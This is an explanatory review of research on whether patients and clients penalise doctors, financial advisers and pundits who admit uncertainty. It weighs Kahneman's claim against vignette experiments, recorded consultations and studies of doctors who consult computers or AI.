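# How patients and clients react when doctors, financial advisers and pundits admit uncertainty

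## What is being asked and how it is measured

Doctors, financial advisers and pundits (commentators who forecast politics or the economy in the media) give their judgement to people who know less than they do, but often they don't know the answer either. A family doctor sees a patient with a stomach ache before there are any test results, and an adviser has to recommend a fund without knowing next year's prices. These experts can admit their doubt or keep quiet about it. Psychologists, medical researchers and economists have studied how clients react, and much of their work bears on the claim that clients punish experts who admit uncertainty, so experts who feign certainty win the business.

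### The claim and the opposing view

The best-known version comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), in a passage that Milan transcribes in *Kahneman on risks from excess confidence and optimism*. Kahneman wrote that experts who admit how little they know "may expect to be replaced by more confident competitors", because clients trust the competitors more. He also argued that people and firms pay more for dangerously misleading information than for the truth.

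The evidence in that passage is too weak to establish its claim. Kahneman quoted a medical source on the professional norm against looking unsure, and he cited the political psychologist Philip Tetlock on which experts news shows invite. Neither piece of evidence shows clients leaving an unsure expert for a more confident one. In the book, Kahneman was predicting whom people will believe, not recommending false confidence. In a newspaper essay of the same year, *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, he advised readers that they can believe an expert who admits uncertainty but should not take high confidence at face value.

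Many practitioners share the prediction. Horacio Falcão and Alena Komaromi write in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that one of them had instructions to make financial advice more precise and certain so that clients would prefer it. *(when) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?*, a dissertation on consumer behaviour, describes a widespread belief that people "prefer, and thus reward" advisers who offer certainty. But a client can prefer one adviser's manner and still give the money to another, so preference does not necessarily lead to reward.

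The opposing view is that honesty earns trust. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (2025) supports it with research on dying patients, who generally want a realistic prognosis even when it is bad, and who see a doctor's honesty as a reason for trust. In the focus groups behind *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?* (2026), a seriously ill patient wished that people would "come clean and say they're uncertain", and described the anger of being left to guess. Outside medicine, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) argue in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* that clients who know the future is uncertain may find it hard to believe an adviser who pretends otherwise.

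Some doctors who took part in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* thought that openness builds trust, while others feared that it would make them look incompetent. Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, finds evidence on both sides, though part of the evidence for distrust concerns doctors who disclose payments from industry rather than uncertainty. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidance from the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, that a doctor who is uncertain about a diagnosis should explain this to the patient.

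### Why the client is in a weak position

Economists call what these experts sell a credence good, meaning a good or service whose seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the example of a car repair. The driver can see whether the car runs afterwards but, if it does, cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment to the old one. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) also counts financial advice as a credence good, and notes that buyers often still don't know what they needed after the purchase.

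That literature is mostly about unnecessary treatment and padded bills, but the same ignorance also keeps patients from finding out whether a confident diagnosis was right. In primary care, where patients usually go first, most symptoms clear up within three months and a third may never be explained, according to research reviewed in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022). If a doctor firmly blames a virus for a cough and the cough goes away in two weeks, the patient concludes that the doctor was right, though the cough might have gone away whatever the cause. The patient never gets feedback (information on whether the expert's statement proved correct). An investor at least sees prices, but one bad year does not refute an adviser who said that a fund would probably rise.

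A client who cannot check an expert's advice may judge it by the expert's manner. The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen, which assumes that people express confidence in proportion to what they know and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. In the paper's example, two friends are choosing between two restaurants. Ben knows nothing about either, but Ava's sister has eaten at both. Ava speaks more confidently, Ben defers to her, and both get the better meal. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that the heuristic lets people who want the same outcome share information efficiently.

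The heuristic is a poor guide when the speaker and listener have different interests. A used-car dealer who promises that an old car will last another five years probably knows more than the customer, but the customer still has good reason to discount the promise. Doctors and financial advisers fall somewhere between Ava and the dealer. Most want their clients to do well, but an adviser who lives on commissions may gain from a sale that leaves the client worse off. Experts who know that clients listen for confidence also have a motive to fake it, and the heuristic works only if most speakers don't do so.

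### Calibration and false certainty

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence turn out true. Suppose two advisers, Ruth and Carl, each make ten forecasts about whether a share will rise or fall, and each gets six right. Ruth says every time that she is 60% confident, and Carl says 95%. Only Ruth's stated confidence matches her record. If Carl's forecasts were independent and each had a 95% chance of being right, he would get four or more wrong in only about one in a thousand sets of ten.

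The difference can cost a client money. A client who believes Carl will accept a bet that risks $9 to win $1, while one who believes Ruth will turn it down. Over ten such bets, Carl's client wins $6 and loses $36. But a client who hears only one forecast from each expert can learn almost nothing about this difference, because Ruth and Carl are equally likely to be right, and when both are right, Carl looks like the better expert.

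Carl's 95% is false certainty, which means expressing more confidence than the evidence, or the speaker's own belief, supports. He may sincerely believe the figure, or he may privately think 60% and say 95% because he expects it to sell. The client hears the same sentence in both cases. People tend to overrate their own estimates, and Gaertig and Simmons cite research suggesting that advisers sometimes also exaggerate knowingly. The claim about feigned certainty concerns this deliberate kind.

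Kahneman's book cites a study that measured a real equivalent of Carl's hit rate. It compared doctors' diagnoses of intensive-care patients who died with the autopsy findings. Doctors who had been "completely certain" of the diagnosis were wrong 40% of the time. Patients who recover do not get autopsies, so the figure probably overstates how often doctors who feel certain are wrong on an ordinary ward. It also measures only calibration, not whether anyone rewarded the doctors for their certainty.

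### Two ways of admitting uncertainty

An expert can express uncertainty as first-person doubt or as an uncertain forecast. In first-person doubt, the expert says that they don't know something. A doctor might say, "I'm not sure what is causing your headaches", and an adviser, "I don't know whether this fund will do well." In an uncertain forecast, the expert describes the event itself as uncertain, using a range, a probability or a phrase such as "more likely than not". The doctor might say, "These headaches will probably stop within a month", and the adviser, "This fund will most likely end the year between 2% down and 8% up."

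Researchers can vary the two separately, as Gaertig and Simmons did in an earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes some of their wording. One adviser prefaces a pick of the Chicago Cubs with "I am not sure", while another gives the Cubs a 57% chance. The second statement expresses no hesitation, since an adviser can be completely sure that the chance is 57%.

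Small changes of grammar can affect what listeners infer, even when the number stays the same. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, compared "I am 90% sure" with "I think there is a 90% chance". Speakers tend to use the first for gaps in their knowledge and the second for matters of luck. Listeners infer from "90% sure" that the speaker is judging this one case from a feeling of knowing, and from "90% chance" that the speaker is thinking of how often such things happen.

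The division is easier to apply to share prices than to illnesses, because next year's price does not exist yet, whereas the patient already has the disease or doesn't. Diagnostic uncertainty means that a clinician cannot yet accurately explain the patient's problem, so it is always partly a matter of what the clinician knows, however they word it. Doctors can also give the differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations for the symptoms that they are still considering, which has no exact parallel in finance. Medical researchers often sort phrases by how explicit they are, too. Dahm and colleagues separate explicit statements ("I don't know") from implicit ones ("could be", "maybe"), so a medical finding about "implicit" uncertainty can't be read directly as a finding about uncertain forecasts.

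### What counts as a reaction

Researchers measure several different things and often describe them all as the effect of uncertainty on clients.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | A rating of the expert's skill or knowledge | Job title, manner |
| Trust | A rating, or a questionnaire about relying on the expert | Length of the relationship |
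| Satisfaction | A rating of the visit or the advice | Bad news, time spent |
| Worry | A rating of how anxious the client feels | How serious the problem is |
| Following the advice | Medicine taken, forecast adopted | Side effects, the client's own opinion |
| Choosing the expert | A pick between two experts, or a return visit | Distance, insurance, lack of rivals |
| Paying | Fees, bids, money placed with an adviser | Whether someone else pays |

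A result for one measure may not hold for another. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants. Trust and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between trust and health behaviours that patients reported, such as taking their medication, was 0.14, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the differences between patients in those behaviours. The correlation with objective results such as blood pressure was roughly zero. Most of the studies measured trust and outcomes at a single point in time, so they cannot show what a change in trust would cause. But the weak correlation with behaviour makes it risky to infer what patients will do from how they rate a doctor.

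Worry is an especially poor proxy for the other measures. A patient who learns that the doctor has not ruled out cancer may sleep badly and still think well of the doctor for telling them. Similarly, a client may rate an adviser half a point lower but keep their account with them. Kahneman's claim is about experts being replaced, so the last two rows of the table test it directly. Gaertig and Simmons note that earlier research on uncertain advice looked at how people evaluated the adviser, or at the quality of people's decisions, but did not directly measure whether they followed the advice.

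### How the studies work

In a vignette experiment, people read or watch an invented encounter and then rate it. Researchers vary one element and assign the versions at random, so they can attribute a difference in ratings to that element. They cannot tell how someone with a real lump and ten years' history with the same doctor would react. Cox and colleagues filmed consultations in which the doctor either voiced doubt, both openly and indirectly, or never acknowledged it, and kept the rest of the consultation constant. Comparing such films shows the combined effect of the doubtful phrases, not the effect of any one phrase. Some surveys don't present an encounter at all. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a review, describes one in which British patients and doctors rated fourteen expressions of uncertainty for their likely effect on patients' confidence, and lists as a limitation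 that the answers are speculation rather than actual reactions.

Cox and colleagues used a crossover study, in which every participant sees both versions of the film, in random order. Because each person's ratings are compared with their own, differences between anxious and calm people largely cancel out, and the study needs fewer participants. The team calculated that 48 people would be enough to detect a one-point difference on a scale from 0 to 10, and recruited 111. The drawback is that the first film can affect the ratings of the second. Cox and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis, but watching two near-identical doctors in a row is still artificial. A patient in a clinic usually sees one doctor, with no more certain version for comparison.

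Other researchers record real consultations, count the doctor's expressions of doubt and survey the patient afterwards. The illness and the relationship are real in these studies, but as Cox and colleagues point out, the method yields only correlations. Doctors presumably say "I don't know" more often when a case is baffling, and patients with baffling complaints may be dissatisfied whatever the doctor says. Conversely, if doctors who are open about doubt also listen longer, expressing doubt could appear to satisfy patients more than it does.

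An incentivised choice puts the participant's own money at stake. In nine of Gaertig and Simmons's twelve studies of 2023, participants predicted a number for each of several upcoming games, such as the points or hits in it. They then saw an adviser's predictions and chose whether those or their own would determine their bonus. The adviser's best guess was the same for everyone, but some participants also saw a confidence interval, a range with the chance that the true value falls inside it, for example a 75% chance that two football teams will score between 30 and 60 points in total. This design measures whether people follow advice when a bad choice could slightly reduce their bonus. It does not measure whether they would hire an adviser or return to one, because participants paid no fee and had no adviser to go back to. In ten of the twelve studies, the "adviser" was a statistical model.

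For pundits, researchers can use audience data such as viewing figures, followers, shares and invitations to appear. These data record what large numbers of people did without knowing they were being studied. Researchers cannot use these data alone to separate the effect of a pundit's confidence from the effects of fame, topic or political side, which also attract audiences. Invitations to news shows also reflect producers' choices, based on their guesses about what viewers want, and viewers may never have had the option of a less certain guest.

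## Experiments that vary what the doctor says

### Five ways of handling doubt about a treatment

In the spring of 1986, patients waiting for appointments at a hospital clinic in Rochester, New York, watched a videotape of another patient's visit. On the tape, a woman with a heart murmur asks whether she needs antibiotics before dental work. The doctor examines her, names the heart defect and prescribes an antibiotic. For *Does Physician Uncertainty Affect Patient Satisfaction?*, Johnson, Levenkron and colleagues (1988) made five versions of the tape that differed only in the minute before the prescription, and showed each of 304 patients one version chosen at random. The patients rated the doctor on 19 statements, such as "I wish I could go to this doctor", on a scale where 5 out of 7 meant "agree". Most also rated how unsure he had seemed about the antibiotic.

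| What the doctor does in the minute that varies | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | How unsure he seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the antibiotic and voices no doubt | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Leaves the room without saying why, comes back and recommends it | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Says he is unsure, then prescribes it anyway because "you have nothing to lose" | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Says he is unsure, then checks a textbook in front of the patient | 4.6 | 4.4 |
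| Says he is unsure, then checks a computer in front of the patient | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The doctor who admitted doubt and prescribed anyway scored 0.4 points lower than the one who voiced none, and the doctor with the textbook scored 0.6 lower. These are moderate gaps, roughly half and two-thirds of the standard deviation of individual ratings (0.9), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Even the doctor with the textbook averaged above the neutral score of 4, and which tape viewers saw explained only 7% of the variation in satisfaction. The doctor who checked a computer did not score reliably lower than the one who voiced no doubt, but with about 60 viewers per tape, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to half a point.

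The doctor who consulted a textbook got the lowest rating of the five, even though he had confirmed that the patient needed the drug and so ended the visit better informed than the doctor who looked nothing up. The doctor who left the room, as doctors do when they consult a book or a colleague out of sight, was rated no lower for it. A doctor who cared only about ratings would therefore look things up where the patient couldn't see. Hiding a moment of doubt this way is not quite false certainty, since the doctor may well have settled the question by the time he returns, but patients had no way to tell him from a doctor who was bluffing.

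Johnson and colleagues traced most of the differences in satisfaction to how unsure the doctor seemed. Patients who thought he was more unsure were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers adjusted for this impression, the only remaining difference was between the doctor who voiced no doubt and the one who left his doubt unresolved. They inferred that patients especially dislike doubt that the doctor does nothing about. The inference is shaky, because patients gave both ratings at the same sitting, and someone who disliked the doctor for another reason may have rated him as unsure too.

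Patients' beliefs about doctors also correlated with their satisfaction, though the correlations were all below 0.3. Those who expected a doctor to know the answer to every medical question were less satisfied with the doctor who used a textbook and the one who left his doubt unresolved, but more satisfied with the one who used a computer. In 1986, patients may have seen a computer as a sign of a modern doctor and a textbook as a sign that he had forgotten something.

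The study has two further limits as evidence about admitting uncertainty. First, the doctor was sure of the diagnosis and unsure only about the treatment, and the answer was in a book on his shelf. Viewers may have rated him lower for not knowing his trade rather than for admitting that nobody could yet know. Second, the questionnaire asked whether people would follow the doctor's instructions and come back to him, but the researchers averaged those answers with all the others because the answers were so closely correlated. The lower scores therefore include some reluctance to return, but there is no separate figure for it.

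### Three wordings for the same stomach ache

Thirty years later, Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, turned to doubt about the diagnosis itself. They recruited 71 parents in a large US city, 89% of them women according to Dahm and colleagues, and asked them to read about a child who had had abdominal pain for three weeks. Tests had been inconclusive. The doctor then explained the situation in one of three ways:

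- "Not sure": the doctor said outright that they were not sure which disease it was.
- Broad differential diagnosis: the doctor said that the pain could be caused by one disease, or by a second or a third.
- "Most likely": the doctor named the disease that was most likely.

Each parent read one version, chosen at random. All three versions were the same after the explanation, according to The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you’re not sure*. The doctor comforted the parent and laid out a plan of further visits and tests over the next fortnight. The parents then answered a 37-item questionnaire online.

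Parents who read "not sure" rated the doctor as less competent, had less trust and confidence in the doctor, and were less inclined to follow the instructions than parents in the other two groups. Parents responded about equally well to the broad differential diagnosis and the "most likely" diagnosis. It is less clear whether satisfaction with the visit, which the team also measured, fell too. A US government website on patient safety lists it among the measures that fell, but the abstract by Bhise and colleagues does not.

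Seventy-one parents in three groups makes about 24 per group, which is enough to detect only a very large effect. The team corrected for making several comparisons, and with that correction a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference is nearly a full standard deviation. That is about twice the gap that Johnson and colleagues found between a doctor who voiced no doubt and one who left it unresolved. So the fact that three measures moved against "not sure" is decent evidence about the direction of the effect, especially as random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. (The groups were not perfectly matched. Their mean ages ran from 36 to 41, as can easily happen with so few people.)

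The study can't estimate the size of the effect well. In this sample, a difference had to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true penalty for saying "not sure" is only 0.3, a study like this one will usually miss it, and any significant estimate will be more than twice the true size. The evidence that the two better-received wordings are received equally well is weaker still, because with 24 parents in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation. The paper gives doctors some reason to prefer "it could be A, B or C" to a plain "I'm not sure", but none to choose between "it could be A, B or C" and "it's most likely A".

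All three doctors were uncertain and let the parent know it. None confidently named a disease, so the experiment cannot show whether a falsely certain doctor would have done better. Writers who cite it as proof that honesty reduces trust in doctors are relying on a comparison that the researchers did not make.

### Two films of the same doctor

Cox and colleagues showed each of their 111 British participants two films in which a doctor speaks to the camera as if to a patient. In one of them, the doctor admits no uncertainty. The patient had come in with a headache for about half of the participants and with a change in bowel habit for the rest. The main question, asked at the end, was which video participants preferred.

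| Complaint, and which film came first | Preferred the more open doctor | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, more open doctor first | 20 | 4 |
| Headache, more open doctor second | 19 | 14 |
| Bowel habit, more open doctor first | 20 | 12 |
| Bowel habit, more open doctor second | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 71 | 40 |

Seventy-one out of 111 is 64%, with a 95% interval in the paper of 55 to 73%. If people had no real preference, a split at least this lopsided would turn up about three times in a thousand. The majority is therefore probably real, but it may be slim.

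In the table, 40 of the 56 people who saw the more open doctor first preferred him (71%), compared with 31 of the 55 who saw him second (56%). Cox and colleagues found no evidence of an order effect, and the gap could well be chance. If it isn't, a plausible reason is that people who had just heard a full explanation noticed what was missing from the shorter one, while people who heard the shorter one first had been fairly content with it.

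Participants also rated each doctor from 0 to 10 right after watching that doctor's film. The researchers set a strict threshold for these ratings and reported 99% intervals, because testing many outcomes at once is likely to produce a false positive.

| Rating | Change when the doctor voiced more doubt | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
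| Satisfaction | +0.21 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
| Trust | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |
| Wish for more tests | +0.31 | −0.70 to 1.31 |
| Likelihood of coming back if symptoms persist | +0.31 | −0.23 to 0.84 |

Only worry clearly changed. The study found no detectable change in trust or perceived competence, and its intervals are narrow enough to make that result informative. They allow for a loss of trust of at most 0.3 points out of 10 and almost no loss of perceived competence. If anything, participants rated the doctor who voiced more doubt as more competent. That difference would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but it did not meet the stricter threshold that the researchers rightly used.

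Participants' written comments help to explain why the averages hardly moved. People reacted to the same feature of the film in opposite ways. One was more worried because the doctor had called cancer unlikely without ruling it out. Another wanted the doctor to mention cancer, because it makes you feel "like you are taken seriously". Several said that the doctor who kept quiet would have left them wondering what he had checked for. A few found the fuller account frightening but still preferred it, including one who would "always rather know the full truth". One person thought that words like "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor sound more honest, while another thought he seemed to lack confidence when he offered a further test if the patient came back.

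### Why the two results are compatible

The two recent experiments seem to contradict each other about openly unsure doctors because they compared different things. Bhise and colleagues found that parents rated a doctor who simply admitted doubt lower than one whose doubt came with possible explanations. Cox and colleagues found that British adults preferred a doctor who admitted doubt and gave explanations and reasons to one who admitted no doubt. Neither team compared a bare "I'm not sure" with no admission of doubt. The closest comparison is the Rochester tape in which the doctor says he is unsure and prescribes anyway, and he did worse than the doctor who kept quiet about any doubt.

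The doctors also differed in how much they knew. In the stomach-ache story, the tests had found nothing useful. In the British films, the tests were reassuring and the doctor had a probable explanation (irritable bowel syndrome in one film), so the doubt was about a small chance of something worse. It is much easier to sound competent while admitting that kind of doubt.

Another difference is that parents who read about one doctor could compare him only with their general idea of how doctors talk, while people who watched both films could see exactly what one doctor left out. *Creating and administering video vignettes* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2023) itself warns that showing people two versions of a consultation may inflate the effects. The ratings people gave after each film fit this worry, because they show hardly any advantage for the more open doctor. A clear preference appears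 only in the final question, which forced people to compare the two.

For that reason, the 64% may be misleading about patients who see only one doctor, since they are closer to the parent with one story. It is more relevant to patients who get a second opinion, because they compare two doctors on the same complaint and can replace one expert with the other. Kahneman's prediction implies that these patients should prefer the more confident doctor, but in this experiment he lost by 40 votes to 71.

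The more open doctor also had longer scripts, an advantage that has little to do with uncertainty. Cox and colleagues assembled them from phrases that several real doctors had used in an earlier study, *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*. They did not pad the other scripts to match because explaining doubt also takes time in real life. The most common reason people gave for preferring the more open doctor was that he told them more. One participant said they liked to know as much as possible about anything, including plumbing. A doctor who spent the extra time confidently explaining the likely diagnosis and what the tests had excluded might have done just as well, or better. A third film with such a doctor would have separated the effect of giving more information from that of admitting uncertainty.

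The other doctor did not mention the doubt, but he didn't quite express false certainty either. He told the patient to come back if the symptoms persisted, and he did not promise that nothing could be wrong. When the researchers tested the films on 14 people beforehand, viewers rated even these versions about 3 out of 10 for how openly the doctor discussed uncertainty, compared with 8 or 9 for the more open versions. A doctor who said "this is definitely not cancer" might have reassured more people, or seemed reckless to them.

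### Who watched the films

Two-thirds of the British participants were 50 or older, two-thirds were women, and three-quarters had a university degree. The researchers recruited them through social media, personal networks and four local patient organisations, which they paid to find people whom social media tended to miss. The participants themselves were unpaid. People who volunteer for a study of how doctors talk probably want more information than most people do, and graduates may find a list of possible diagnoses easier to follow.

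Cox and colleagues found no difference in preference between graduates and others, but only 26 participants lacked a degree. With so few, the study could not reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups. A difference that large would matter, because the overall majority was only 14 points above an even split. The sample's age is less of a problem for predicting what clinic patients prefer than what the general public prefers, because older people see doctors more often.

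The Rochester patients were a more ordinary group. Half had never been to college, more than a quarter had a family income under $10,000 a year, and the researchers approached them in a clinic. They were also the group that penalised doubt. The two studies are 36 years apart and differ in country, kind of doubt and nearly every other respect, so comparing them can't show whether people with less education want a surer doctor. Johnson and colleagues found that schooling had no effect on satisfaction overall, but did not report whether it changed how patients reacted to doubt.

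The British participants also filled in a standard 12-item scale of how badly they tolerate uncertainty. Their scores didn't predict whether they preferred the doctor who mentioned uncertainty or the one who didn't, or how they rated the doctor. This study therefore doesn't help doctors judge from a patient's temperament or education how much doubt to admit.

### Whether worry is a reason to keep quiet

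Cox and colleagues concluded from their experiment that when a doctor cannot tell how much a patient wants to know, the doctor should err on the side of disclosing uncertainty. They argued partly that if most patients prefer disclosure, routinely disclosing will suit more of them than routinely keeping quiet. They also considered the alternatives and found them worse. Guessing from education or ethnicity invites bias, and there is evidence that doctors already tell black patients less than white ones. Asking patients what they want to know is inadequate because patients cannot ask about something they have never heard of, and few people with a sudden headache know that a normal brain scan does not exclude a bleed.

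Counting how many people favour disclosure is the weakest part of the argument, because it ignores how strongly they feel. If the 64% would only quite like to know more and some of the 36% would lie awake for a week, disclosure might do more harm than good despite majority support. Worry rose by about one point out of ten, which suggests that such a strong reaction is unusual. But that figure is an average, and the participants knew that the headache was not their own.

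In *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, two of the same researchers make a case that depends less on votes. They use a common philosophical definition of harm, under which an event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. By that standard, some worry does no harm because it makes people act. A patient who knows that the doctor has not ruled out something serious has a reason to come back if the pain gets worse. The paper cites research on missed cancers in which patients had taken a first, harmless diagnosis as final. Worry does harm when it is out of proportion to the danger or when the patient can do nothing about the danger, but the researchers argue that even then the value of knowing may outweigh the harm.

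Worry could plausibly lead patients to return in time, but nobody has shown that it does. In the films, voicing doubt did not detectably change how likely people thought they were to come back. Most gave a very high figure for both doctors, which left little room for an increase, and saying that one would return is much easier than arranging time off work to do it. Johnson and colleagues, whose results were much less favourable to candour, came to the same ethical conclusion in 1988. They thought that doctors must admit uncertainty even if it makes patients somewhat less satisfied, and that a calm, reassuring manner might reduce this effect, though they did not test whether it would.

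### Doctors who consult a computer

Apart from the British films, there seem to be no new randomised studies from 2025 or 2026 of doctors who voice doubt about a diagnosis. More experiments have tested how patients react when a doctor consults a computer or an AI system in front of them. Doing so shows that the doctor needs help, even without the words "I'm not sure", so patients who rate such a doctor lower might be reacting to the doctor's uncertainty.

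Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients derogate physicians who use a computer-assisted diagnostic aid*, asked students to imagine that they had a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. Their doctor diagnosed them unaided, with a computer program, or with a program developed at a prestigious medical centre. Students rated doctors who used a program lower on diagnostic ability and professionalism, and were less satisfied with them. This differs from the Rochester result, in which the doctor with the computer did better than the one with the book. But the Rochester doctor had already admitted that he was unsure, so the computer could only help him. The students were comparing a doctor who used a program with one who apparently needed no help.

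In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether the students simply disliked doctors who needed help. They added a doctor who consulted another specialist. The students rated that doctor virtually the same as one who made the diagnosis alone, and gave lower ratings only to the doctor who used a computer. Asking a colleague is at least as clear an admission of not knowing as typing symptoms into a program, so the students appear to have penalized the doctor for using the computer rather than for being unsure.

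*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports a larger experiment, this time with AI, that had a similar result. In January 2025, 1,276 US adults saw an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group's advertisement did not mention AI. The other three groups each read that the doctor used it for one purpose, either diagnosis, choosing treatments or administration. On a five-point scale, the doctor who used AI for diagnosis scored 3.66 for competence, against 3.85 for the doctor who did not mention it, and 3.62 against 3.88 for trustworthiness. Empathy ratings were lower by a similar amount.

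A doctor who lets AI handle the paperwork has admitted nothing about their medical knowledge, yet this doctor also scored lower on all four measures, including competence (3.71) and trustworthiness (3.66). The three AI versions did not differ reliably from one another. If people had read the use of AI as an admission of diagnostic doubt, the paperwork version should not have lowered the ratings. People seem to have a general reservation about AI in medicine, so the results don't show how much saying "I don't know" would lower a doctor's ratings.

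Reis and colleagues measured whether people would book an appointment, which few other studies in this field have done. Willingness fell from 3.61 to 3.16 when the advertisement mentioned AI for diagnosis. This drop of 0.4 standard deviations was nearly twice the drop in perceived competence, so a modest fall in people's opinion of a doctor can accompany a larger fall in their willingness to become patients. However, participants only stated their intentions about a fictional doctor, and they had no rival advertisement to choose instead.

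A year earlier, the same team had found a similar bias in two experiments with 2,280 people, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). Everyone read the same medical advice, worded with the same certainty, but some thought it came from a doctor, some from an AI, and some from a doctor working with an AI. Believing that an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, was enough to make people find the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and to make them less willing to follow it.

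Surveys suggest that many people prefer a doctor who works without help. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 63% of 524 US adults put the most trust in a doctor who relied on their own expertise to make a complex diagnosis, while 27% put the most trust in one who made a diagnosis first and then asked an AI for a second opinion. People react differently when they have a particular doctor in mind. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), patients mostly said their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new tools. Many based their trust on years of dealing with their doctor, a history that people don't have with a doctor they see in an advertisement.

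## What patients report after real consultations

In studies of real consultations, the patients are ill themselves and often already know the doctor. These studies show only correlations, so their results depend heavily on which patients hear the doctor express doubt and what else the doctor tells them.

### Doubt and the explanations that come with it

For *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000), Gordon, Joos and Byrne taped visits by 216 patients to 43 doctors who saw them regularly. Dahm and colleagues identify the setting as a veterans' clinic in Portland, Oregon. All the patients were men, 62 years old on average, with chronic illnesses that needed medication. The researchers counted direct statements of uncertainty, such as "I don't know" or "It's not clear", and found them in 71% of the visits.

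Gordon and colleagues found that patients were more satisfied when their doctor voiced more doubt. But doctors who voiced more doubt also gave more information, made more positive remarks and did more to treat the patient as a partner, all of which patients liked. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviors, doubt no longer predicted satisfaction.

Gordon and colleagues found that doctors who admit doubt also tend to give more information and treat patients as partners, and that admitting doubt doesn't help predict satisfaction once researchers account for this other talk. Dahm and colleagues take this to mean that admitting doubt pleases patients if the doctor combines it with information and partnership, but the result doesn't show that the combination matters. To show that, researchers would have to find that doubt raises satisfaction with doctors who explain a lot but not with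 doctors who explain little.

Adjusting for explanation could also hide a real benefit of admitting uncertainty. A doctor who says "it's not clear" will often go on to say why. If the admission prompts an explanation that patients like, the adjustment removes part of the admission's effect. A correlation can't show which account is right, but either way, these patients did not think less of their doctors for admitting doubt.

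### Which patients hear doubt

Gordon and colleagues also found that doctors voiced more doubt to patients who had more education, wanted more information and asked more questions. This could distort the results in either direction. Curious patients may leave more satisfied because they got answers, which would make it look as if patients like hearing doubt, or they may be harder to satisfy, which would have the opposite effect. Doctors who described themselves as reluctant to disclose uncertainty also voiced less of it, so comparing visits with more and less doubt partly means comparing different kinds of doctor.

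Expressing doubt may look worse for patients than it is, because doctors seem to express more of it in difficult cases. *Quantifying implicit uncertainty in primary care consultations* (Stortenbeker, Houwen and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2,590 statements by 18 Dutch GPs (family doctors) in 82 consultations and counted hedges such as "maybe" and "might". The odds that a statement contained a hedge were about one and a half times as high when the patient's symptoms had no medical explanation.

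Suppose that patients with a clear diagnosis rate their visit 9 out of 10 and patients with a baffling complaint rate it 7, whatever the doctor says. A doctor sees 100 of each, and voices doubt to 20 of the clear cases and 80 of the baffling ones. The visits with doubt will average 7.4 and the visits without it 8.6. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that voicing doubt lowered ratings by 1.2 points, when it had no effect.

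In a Dutch study, Stortenbeker and colleagues measured patients' anxiety before and after the visit and found that hedging was unrelated to the change. Worry rose by about one point out of ten in Cox and colleagues' films, but the doctor in those films talked openly about serious illnesses that he had not fully excluded, while the Dutch team counted words like "probably", which patients may hardly notice. The Dutch study is small and did not measure trust or satisfaction.

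### The same chest pain for a hundred doctors

Epstein and colleagues (2007) accounted for difficult cases by sending the same cases to every doctor. As Medical Xpress reported in *Patients wonder, 'Could this be something serious?'* (2007), 100 family doctors and general internists around Rochester, New York, agreed to two unannounced visits from actors within a year. The actors carried hidden recorders and posed as new 48-year-old patients with chest pain. Some described typical acid reflux, and others described a vague pain that was hard to explain. All asked leading questions such as "Do you think this could be something serious?" The researchers also surveyed 4,746 real patients in the doctors' waiting rooms, and about 96% of the people they approached took part.

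According to Dahm and colleagues, doctors who expressed explicit doubt to actors posing as patients, such as "I don't know", did not get lower ratings from their real patients for trust, satisfaction or knowledge of the patient. Every doctor saw the same two roles, so harder cases do not explain why some doctors voiced doubt.

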